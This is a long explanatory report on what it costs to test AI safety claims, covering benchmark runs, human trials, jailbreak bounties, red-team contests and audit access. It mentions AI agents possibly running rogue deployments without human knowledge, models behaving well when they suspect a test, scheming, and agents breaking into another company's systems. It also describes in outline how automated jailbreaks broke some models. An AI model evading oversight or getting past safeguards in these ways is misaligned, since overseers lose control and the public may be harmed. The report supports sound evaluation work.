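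METR still warned that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge or permission. It thought they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, but it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Past incidents can support such a forecast but can't verify it. Staged experiments may provide the only direct evidence available in advance of a danger that nobody has yet seen outside a test, which is a reason to run them with proper controls.

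## What it costs to run and repeat an evaluation

In PaperBench, a test from OpenAI, an AI agent tries to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Evaluating one agent costs about $9,500, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, a group that studies AI testing. Most of that is the estimated $8,000 for running o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, at about $400 a paper. Each attempt also needs a graphics processor for 12 hours, which adds $360 for the 20 papers at the article's rate of $1.50 an hour. A second model, o3-mini, grades the work against a checklist of 8,316 items for $66 a paper, or $1,320 in total. Using o1 as the grader too would cost about $830 a paper, twice as much as the attempt itself.

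Estimates like this usually leave out staff time. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up a single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules) could take a person-week. The Decoder describes a METR test that valued expert work at $150 an hour. At that rate, a 40-hour week would cost $6,000.

Someone should also check the tasks. According to the EvalEval article, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a test of customer service. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.7 to check for faulty tasks at about $0.60 per task checked, or $200 to $400 for a 500-task benchmark. A single run of the benchmark would often cost more.

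### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to speed up agent tests and make them easier to compare. Their software reduced setup from weeks to hours and ran tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

Costs varied widely between benchmarks. An evaluation on ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, cost $13 on average, while one on Online Mind2Web, which tests website use, cost more than $450. Model prices varied even more. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. The researchers never ran Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else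 combined.

Costs also depend on the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one scaffold scored 42% for $171, and Claude Sonnet 4 with another scored 40% for $1,577. The models differed too, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap. The EvalEval article cites a better comparison by the Exgentic project, which spent $22,000 running different agent configurations on identical tasks. The most expensive configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest. The article attributes this mainly to the choice of scaffold, though it doesn't list the models or prices. Someone who repeats a developer's test with a different scaffold may therefore pay a very different amount, and may not get the same score.

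HAL's researchers paid for a set of τ-bench runs, then had to throw out the results when they discovered that the scaffold's built-in examples included test questions. Agents also ran into obstacles such as crashed browsers and missing files in about 40% of the failed tasks they examined on three benchmarks. A checker who looked only at the scores would have blamed the models for some of these failures.

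### Newer models and prices

The highest price the EvalEval article gives for an agent benchmark is $2,829, for one run of GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and reasoning. The model, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, scored only 28.5%. The price leaves out the discounts that companies give for reusing text they have already processed. Princeton University's *HAL* site lists a later run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.5% for $178. OpenAI had also cut o3's price by 80% since its release, so $2,829 is a poor guide to the normal cost of testing an agent.

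*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what it cost to run three newer models on five benchmarks, at June 2026 prices. One pass through the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified cost $715 with a Claude 5 model, $760 with GPT-5.5 and $935 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. On GAIA, the Claude model cost $1,305, GPT-5.5 cost $122 and Gemini cost $297. The most expensive run cost $2,270, for the Claude model on programming problems that include images.

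Testing is still expensive even though models have become cheaper, partly because evaluators give better models longer tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of whether agents can operate a computer, allows up to 250 turns per task, compared with 100 in the benchmark it builds on. In the METR test that The Decoder describes, each of six models had a budget of up to $10,000 for trying to speed up the training of a small language model.

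### Why one run is not enough

Most of HAL's results come from a single run of each agent on each task. The EvalEval article estimates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000, which is eight times $40,000. Nobody has spent this money. A study that gave six models three attempts each at PaperBench would cost about $171,000.

Repeating a test matters because an agent can do well once and badly the next time. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measured this by running six pairings of coding agents and models many times on the same prediction task. The average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is smaller than the standard deviation of a typical pairing's scores from run to run, which was 0.0107. A checker would need about 20 runs of each pairing to have a four-in-five chance of telling the best from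 the worst.

A benchmark with many tasks partly solves this problem, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. *OSWorld-Pro* used one run per model partly for this reason and partly because each run could cost thousands of dollars. But the overall score is still uncertain. If an agent passes about half of 300 tasks, the 95% margin of error is nearly six percentage points either way. Online Mind2Web has 300 tasks, so the difference between 42% and 40% in HAL's results could easily be due to chance.

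Adding more tasks also doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. According to the EvalEval article, agents that pass 60% of τ-bench tasks in one run may pass only 25% if they have to succeed eight times in a row. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, agents would pass only 1.7% of tasks all eight times. The higher figure of 25% means that agents nearly always pass some tasks and often fail others. Anyone who plans to rely on an agent every day needs to know how consistent it is, which a single run can't show.

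Much of the money spent on repeating evaluation tasks buys no new information. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A checker can save money by running every task a few times and then repeating only those with mixed results. But a few successes don't rule out a rare failure, so this method doesn't work for claims that an agent almost never does something harmful.

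HAL's researchers have paused adding new models so they can work on measuring reliability. That should make the leaderboard's results more trustworthy, but its rankings will leave out the newest models in the meantime.

### Shrinking a benchmark

Running fewer tasks works well for simple questions. HELM, a large test of language models from 2022, cost up to $10,926 per model in usage charges. The EvalEval article cites an analysis that cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking. Another project reduced MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Many questions contribute little to a ranking because almost every model gets them right or almost every one gets them wrong.

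Agent benchmarks can't be shortened as much. They usually contain dozens or hundreds of tasks, each with many steps, and results change with the scaffold. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, suggests keeping only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts passed. These tasks give the most information about an agent's ability, which is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) when a fraction *p* of attempts pass. The product is 0.25 for a task that half pass, 0.21 at either end of Ndzomga's range, and about 0.01 for a task that 99% pass. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks while largely preserving the rankings. The EvalEval article puts the possible reduction at a factor of 2 to 3.5.

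Shi and colleagues shorten the runs instead. Their program monitors an agent and stops it once the outcome seems clear, for example when the agent keeps trying the same edit and getting the same error. This eliminated 13% to 26% of the steps, and the program predicted the outcome correctly 89% to 97% of the time. An evaluator could combine both methods, but *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a partial test can save money while covering the wrong groups of tasks.

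Tests in which an agent trains models are hard to shrink, because the grader scores the trained model and so the training has to finish first. MLE-Bench has 75 machine-learning competitions and gives the agent 24 hours on a graphics processor for each, or 1,800 hours in total. Evaluators can choose fewer competitions or set a shorter time limit, but they then measure something narrower. OpenAI made a narrower version of PaperBench that grades an agent's code without running it, which costs about $4,200. Not all tests of this kind are expensive. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports that one full run of its five research tasks costs a little over $300 in model charges and about $360 in computing.

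| Kind of test | Example | Cost of one evaluation | Reduction that keeps the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | HELM | $85 to $10,926 in model charges | 100 to 200 times |
| Agent tasks | GAIA on HAL | $7.80 to $2,829 | 2 to 3.5 times |
| Tasks that train models | MLE-Bench with o1-preview | About $5,500 | Almost none |

A shortened benchmark can rank agents correctly but estimate their scores poorly. In Ndzomga's study, the rankings from shortened and full benchmarks had a rank correlation of at least 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. Predicted scores were less reliable, explaining 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest setting but only 65% for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. A new scaffold might raise every agent's score by a similar amount, leaving the order unchanged.

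A ranking isn't enough to check a claim about a failure rate. A safety test with 14,000 independent prompts and no failures would support an upper limit of about 1 in 4,700 on the failure rate. Cutting the test to 100 prompts would weaken the limit to about 1 in 33, even if the shorter test ranked every model correctly. Ndzomga's rule would also discard any task that agents pass 99.9% of the time, though those are the tasks where a checker would have to look for rare failures. Stopping runs early and predicting their outcomes can't show whether an agent fails once in 10,000 runs if even 3% of the predictions are wrong.

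### Trials with people

Testing claims about what people can do with AI requires human participants. For example, developers and critics have long disagreed about whether chatbots could help someone with little training do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes how the nonprofit Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices and harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants had eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks without human help, and scientists who didn't know who had used AI judged the results.

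Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed this result. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Active Site estimated that AI multiplied an average novice's chance of success by between 0.69 and 2.4, so the trial made a very large effect unlikely but couldn't rule out a doubling.

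A bigger trial could have answered the question more precisely. The researchers would have needed about 700 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6% to 12%.

In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers put its cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Four people also spent more than a year on the trial. The researcher thought finding skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than money, and noted that LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, had cost $2.9 million to create. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing an extra model with participants already enrolled adds little to the total.

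Trials also take much longer than the days or few weeks that companies typically have between finishing a model and deploying it. Four new leading models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. The METR post therefore recommends running trials about twice a year alongside quicker tests of each model. This would be a reasonable compromise for a model that a company can still restrict after release, but it wouldn't help with one whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't take those back.

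The results may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but only 29 had gone on to use the right materials and method. Newer models no longer made several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect. Because the trial's researchers had kept detailed records, the reanalysis was possible without another eight weeks in a laboratory.

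Computer-based tests are easier to organize than laboratory tests but may give a different answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that AI substantially helped novices, who had up to 13 hours for each of the hardest biology problems. Because those problems involved no laboratory work, the two results are compatible, but someone who had seen only the computer-based test might have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory.

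Whether the trial was worth $1.9 million depends on how much it changed people's minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the results and one another's predictions. The trial gave the forecasters some shared evidence, though it didn't prove any of them right.

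### Paying people to set a baseline

METR also pays people to work on tasks so that it can compare them with AI. It reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it, so METR first has to find experts and time them.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used about 460 human attempts at one collection of tasks, 286 of which were successful and usable. METR recorded people's screens and voices to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. Including the other collections, the study used more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of human work. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on these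 attempts, not counting infrastructure. The team had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the margins of error acceptable.

As AI improves, METR needs longer tasks, and measuring how long people take to do them costs more. By January 2026 its collection had grown from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31. Having three experts attempt each of the 31 would take at least 744 hours, or $111,600 at $150 an hour.

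Having few human attempts makes the results less certain. The blogger ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that if the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks then looked harder. But the rate at which the horizons doubled changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data therefore supports claims about how fast AI is improving better than claims that a particular model can handle, say, four-hour tasks.

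Testing a model takes less time than setting the baseline. METR runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in total. This should take a day, but METR says it usually takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI's research abilities were also getting harder to measure.

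METR has looked for designs that don't depend on timing unaided experts. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours trying to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compares the two models directly, but it covers only one task and doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

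### Compared with a training budget

These sums are small compared with what developers spend on training, which the EvalEval article puts at $50 million to $100 million for a leading model. Even at the lower figure, HAL's $40,000 is less than 0.1% of the training cost, eight repeats would be 0.6%, and the Active Site trial is less than 4%. Cost is therefore a poor excuse for a leading developer to publish a safety claim without testing it.

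The argument is weaker for small models. The research group EleutherAI released 2,464 saved versions of its Pythia models so others could study how models change during training. Testing all of these versions could cost more than training the models did.

For outsiders, the cost of an evaluation should be compared with their own budgets rather than a developer's training budget. The EvalEval article notes that one GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget, and that universities don't usually set aside computing money for evaluation. A university group with $50,000 a year for computing could pay for one survey the size of HAL, but eight repeats would take more than six years of that budget. A journalist with $1,000 for a story could run SWE-bench Verified once at June 2026 prices, but would have no money left to check whether the result holds. An institute with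 $4 million a year would spend almost all of it on two trials like Active Site's. Some government bodies can afford much more, and the UK AI Security Institute has run agent experiments with millions of steps. HAL depended on grants from several funders and free model use from OpenAI and Google.

Outsiders can still check many claims cheaply. According to Ndzomga, running one agent through most of HAL's benchmarks costs a median of about $800. A small test may be enough to refute a badly wrong claim. If evaluators shared the records of their runs, others wouldn't have to pay for the same runs again. The costs are hardest to avoid for claims about the newest models, rare failures or what people can do with AI.

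Waiting would also save money. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, estimates that testing new AI abilities thoroughly and promptly might cost millions of dollars a year. Running a model with the same abilities soon becomes much cheaper, but by then those abilities are also available to many more people, including any who want to misuse them.

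## What it costs to find a flaw by attacking a system

One successful attack can refute a claim that nobody can misuse a chatbot, so the cost of refuting the claim is the cost of finding that attack. In July 2026 FAR.AI estimated this cost for four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It estimated that an attacker could break Grok 4.5 for about $58 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. FAR.AI found no way to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend more than $14,000.

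A *jailbreak* is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and a *universal jailbreak* works on many different harmful requests. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the requests in one area, such as biological weapons or hacking. Its software combined known techniques automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts. The dollar figures exclude the cost of building this software and apply to an attacker with little skill. Against some models, expert help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

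### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, measures this effort in hours. It compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. Testers posed as attackers who wanted help with biological misuse. They broke the first system in 10 minutes, using a flaw that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required them to develop a new jailbreak. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, the first attack would cost $25 and the second at least $1,050.

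This forty-fold increase suggests that the second system's safeguards are stronger, but it also means that a false claim about them takes forty times as long to refute. If both developers had said that no universal jailbreak existed, both would have been wrong, but a tester with only an hour would have refuted only the first developer's claim.

Seven hours is little work for an institute, and UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Some newer safeguards have taken far more work to attack. In 2026 Anthropic reported that over 1,700 hours of attacks on an improved version of its filters, with 198,000 attempts, found one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak. At $150 an hour, the labor would cost over $255,000.

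The time an attack takes also depends on what the attacker asks for. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A developer could truthfully advertise the five-hour figure and still mislead customers about the other harms. A more capable model is also not necessarily harder to break. In data from a public competition, UK AISI found that differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance to attack. The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to how much effort the developer puts into them.

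### Who pays the attackers

Salaried testers earn the same whether or not they find anything, so they can spend weeks on a difficult system and then report that they failed. Taxpayers fund the teams at the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic gave both teams direct access to the scores its filters assigned to their prompts, which helped them refine their attacks. Contractors usually charge for their time too, so two of them working a 40-hour week at $150 an hour each would cost $12,000 even if they found nothing.

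Bounties pay only for successful attacks. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2024 and raised this to $25,000 in 2025. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now pays up to $35,000, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten dangerous questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI doubled its main reward to $50,000 in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

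Bounties can buy a lot of labor for little money. Anthropic estimates that in the first test of its filters, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of them found a universal jailbreak. If one person had won the full $15,000 bounty, the group would have earned an average of about $5 an hour.

Anthropic then opened a challenge to the public for a week in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

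The UK institute worked with Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, on a larger contest that spring. Participants tried to make 22 anonymous AI agents misbehave in 44 specific ways, such as giving out private data. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists the institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as sponsors, and British and American government experts as judges. In a month, participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025). Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, puts the number of participants at nearly 2,000.

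| Program | Who paid | Did payment depend on success? | Amount | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute's test of the second system | UK government | No | At least $1,050 of expert time | Institute staff | One universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's first bounty | Anthropic | Yes | Up to $15,000 | 183 | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge | Anthropic | Yes | $55,000 | 339 | One universal jailbreak |
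| Agent competition | UK institute and three developers | Yes | $171,800 | Nearly 2,000 | 62,000 successful attacks |

A later Gray Swan competition drew more than 400 people, who made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models. CAISI reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model. In October 2026 Gray Swan announced another contest with $300,000 in prizes.

### Cost per flaw

The cost per flaw is total spending divided by the number of distinct flaws found, and both numbers are hard to determine. Dividing the agent competition's $171,800 in prizes by its 62,000 successful attacks gives $2.77 per attack, but many of those attacks must have exploited the same weaknesses. If each kind of misbehavior in each model counts as one flaw, there were at most 22 × 44 = 968 flaws to find, so each flaw found cost at least $177 in prizes on average. A developer might count fewer flaws, because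 a single repair could stop many kinds of misbehavior.

The total cost of finding a flaw should include unpaid time. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes in its public challenge and learned of one universal jailbreak. If the 339 participants spent ten hours each, at $150 an hour, their time was worth another $508,500. Anthropic found the flaw cheaply because the participants who won nothing bore most of the cost.

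Someone also has to check what the attackers submit. In June 2026, a researcher claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that, according to Anthropic, some of the outputs hadn't come from the model, and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it also had the records needed to check which outputs came from the model.

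Flaws also differ too much in severity for a simple count to be useful. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use, and is easy to find. The score can change without any change to the model. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect Log4Shell. A developer scoring flaws in its own product may want the scores to be low, and the draft partly guards against this by letting reviewers raise the calculated score but not lower it.

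### What a failed attack proves

Suppose a serious attempt to break a model costs $100,000 and succeeds one time in ten. A $25,000 prize is then worth $2,500 on average to someone who tries, so they can expect to lose $97,500. They would need a $1 million prize to break even. Even an attacker certain to succeed would lose $75,000. Nobody would try for the money, and the prize would go unclaimed whether or not the model was secure.

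Paying only the first winner lowers each team's expected earnings. If ten teams each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, but only one can win the $25,000, so each team's expected prize is about $1,600. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had a first-winner rule for its main prize. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, so a second team can still earn something if it finds a different one.

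People also enter out of curiosity or to build a reputation. Prizes in the agent competition, which lasted a month, averaged about $86 per participant. An unclaimed prize can therefore be useful evidence if the sponsor publishes how many people tried, how long they spent and how skilled they were. The 3,000 hours spent on Anthropic's first bounty are much better evidence about its filters than the unclaimed $15,000 prize.

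How much evidence failed attempts provide depends on how likely each one was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose a checker starts with a 50% belief that a universal jailbreak exists, and that a serious attempt would find it one time in ten. One failed attempt should lower that belief to 47%. Ten failures should lower it to 26%, and 30 should lower it to 4%, at a cost of $3 million. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Thirty teams that all try the same well-known techniques provide much less evidence than 30 teams with different ideas.

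FAR.AI similarly cautions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that withstanding the particular attacks it ran, as two models did, is "not a certificate of safety". The test is more informative about the two models that failed, since their developers can't blame a $58 jailbreak on an exceptionally rich or talented attacker.

### Paying again after each update

After a developer repairs a flaw, somebody has to test the repair. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one of them. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026)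 described the outcome as a "fragile truce".

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. By that account the flaw was minor, but responding to it took a lot of work. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic also began setting up a team to watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock. The company thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model immune, so it should expect to do this kind of work again.

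Some repeat tests are cheap because software can run them automatically. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing. This shows whether old flaws have returned, but finding new ones takes new work, and OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks. Repeating a 1,700-hour campaign for four updates a year would cost just over $1 million in labor at $150 an hour.

Outside attackers also have to start again when a new model replaces the one they are testing. OpenAI ended testing of GPT-5.5 under its bounty on July 27, 2026, after which only GPT-5.6 was in scope. Someone who had nearly broken the older model would have had to repeat much of the work on the newer one to earn anything. A successful attack on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, stays valid much longer. The developer can't repair copies that people already have, so a refutation of its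 safety claim remains true of those copies.

### Legal risk and safe harbors

For an outsider who attacks a system without permission, the legal risk can easily cost more than the attack. A 1% chance of a $100,000 legal bill would add an average of $1,000 to the $58 cost of breaking Grok 4.5. Legal risk also deters honest researchers more than criminals, because researchers publish their results under their own names.

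In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two kinds of safe harbor. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue people for good-faith safety research that follows accepted rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical one, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. A company can't always tell a researcher from a criminal by their prompts, and a criminal could pretend to be doing research. They suggested having universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, or giving suspended researchers a fair way to appeal. Vetting takes time, though, and may exclude capable people who don't belong to an institution.

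Anthropic and OpenAI give a narrower kind of permission through their jailbreak bounties. Researchers apply, and those accepted may attack the company's models under the program's rules. Anthropic also gives them free access to a model for testing. In return, they sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants may not reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it, or publish the test questions or details of the safeguards. A successful attacker can therefore get a flaw fixed and collect up to $35,000, but can't tell customers that the developer's safety claim was false unless the developer agrees.

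## How many checkers there are and what they are allowed to see

People who attack a chatbot for a bounty mostly see what a customer sees. Many safety claims are about things customers never see, such as how a company trains its models or monitors the AI agents its own staff use. Few people have the skills to check those claims, and even fewer have permission to check them.

### Counting the checkers

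Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that a few hundred people worked full-time on specialized evaluation of the most advanced AI. They put the UK AI Security Institute's budget at £66 million a year.

METR's funding has grown quickly. In November 2025 METR (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, roughly the cost of training one leading model. At $150 an hour, a 2,000-hour working year costs $300,000. The $71 million would therefore pay for about 237 years of expert work if METR bought nothing else, but the METR team that moved into Anthropic's offices in October had six people.

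Developers can pay far more than that for expertise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion, 70 times what METR raised. Goodfire reportedly declined.

Whether a few hundred people are enough depends on what they check and how thoroughly. Four leading models came out during the eight weeks of Active Site's laboratory trial in 2025, a rate of 26 a year. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, has assigned six people to OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. One project of that size for every leading model would take 52 person-years annually. Apollo's project covers only one danger, but Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behavior, poor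 information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. A similar project for each kind would raise the annual total to 208 person-years, which could occupy most of the field.

Checking companies on a regular schedule would take fewer people than checking every model. Brundage and colleagues name seven developers with safety policies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. One project a year on each kind of risk at each company would take 56 person-years. But a company may finish a much stronger model the week after the checkers leave.

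An expert on deceptive models can't fill in for an expert on viruses, but these sums treat checkers as interchangeable. Most checkers also work from outside the companies, and Brundage and colleagues found that few companies take part in deeper assessments, and that those that do take part voluntarily.

### What an auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. At one of the higher levels, an auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are bad. The earlier example of the made-up developer whose filter supposedly blocks 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon can show how the levels differ.

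At level 1, which takes a few weeks to a few months, the auditor tests several versions of the model with the filter on and off, and can read the model's written reasoning. The company provides an overview of its safeguards, an organization chart and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditor trusts that those statements are true and that customers get the same model and filter.

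A Level 2 audit takes months at least. The auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, reads the records of who approved the release, asks about past incidents and interviews staff in several departments. A statistical signature of the model helps confirm that customers are using the version the auditor tested. But the auditor still has to trust that the company's logs are genuine and its samples representative, so the audit can catch mistakes but will probably miss fraud.

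At level 3, the lead auditor stays for years, can look inside every model, and may examine anything that seems worrying. Cryptographic records would make it harder for the company to supply altered logs. Level 4 auditors would assume that the company might be deceiving them. They would need a full picture of its computing hardware, since the company could otherwise train or run a model without their knowledge. Brundage and colleagues compare the result to the verification that an international treaty would require.

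Audits at higher levels take more work because the auditor has to gather evidence for things they would take on trust at a lower level. Company staff also have to find the records, sit for interviews and protect secrets. Auditors may have to read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend level 1 as the minimum for developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. They think the higher levels suit cases where an error would do more harm, or where the company has strong reasons to cut corners.

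Wider access also makes auditors less likely to draw a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it. An auditor might find that a company's flagship chatbot is well controlled and never learn about an internal research model with broader permissions. Or the public product might be secure while the computers that store the model are easy to break into, so a thief could run the model without any filter. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

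### How access saves work

Access can replace a lot of testing. For example, a checker with the right logs could have found the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters by comparing the list of conversations with the list of filtered ones.

Reading a model's reasoning can also save work. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, a checker who sees only its answers may have to run many variations of the test to find that out. A checker who can read its reasoning might find the suspicion written there, although models don't always write it down.

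Outside evaluators have often received a model only shortly before its release, after some problems have already occurred. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an attack in which OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. A company's own staff may also use a dangerous model for months before customers can. And some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent, which nobody can learn by questioning the model.

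In its June 2026 progress report, METR said that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access allowed it to draw a conclusion about the four companies' agents without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

More access can also mean more work for checkers. OpenAI has agreed to let the nonprofit research lab Transluce review a large number of transcripts from training and testing over six weeks. A person who read one transcript every five minutes, 40 hours a week, would finish 2,880 in six weeks. For comparison, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for its incident review. Embedded evaluators therefore need software to do most of the reading and permission to run it on the company's systems.

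### The pilot with four companies

From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR tried out a new process for examining the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote a single public report.

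In earlier projects, companies sometimes required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. This time they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made minor changes in response to their comments.

Any of the companies could have left without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding. Companies could also redact or anonymize their own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

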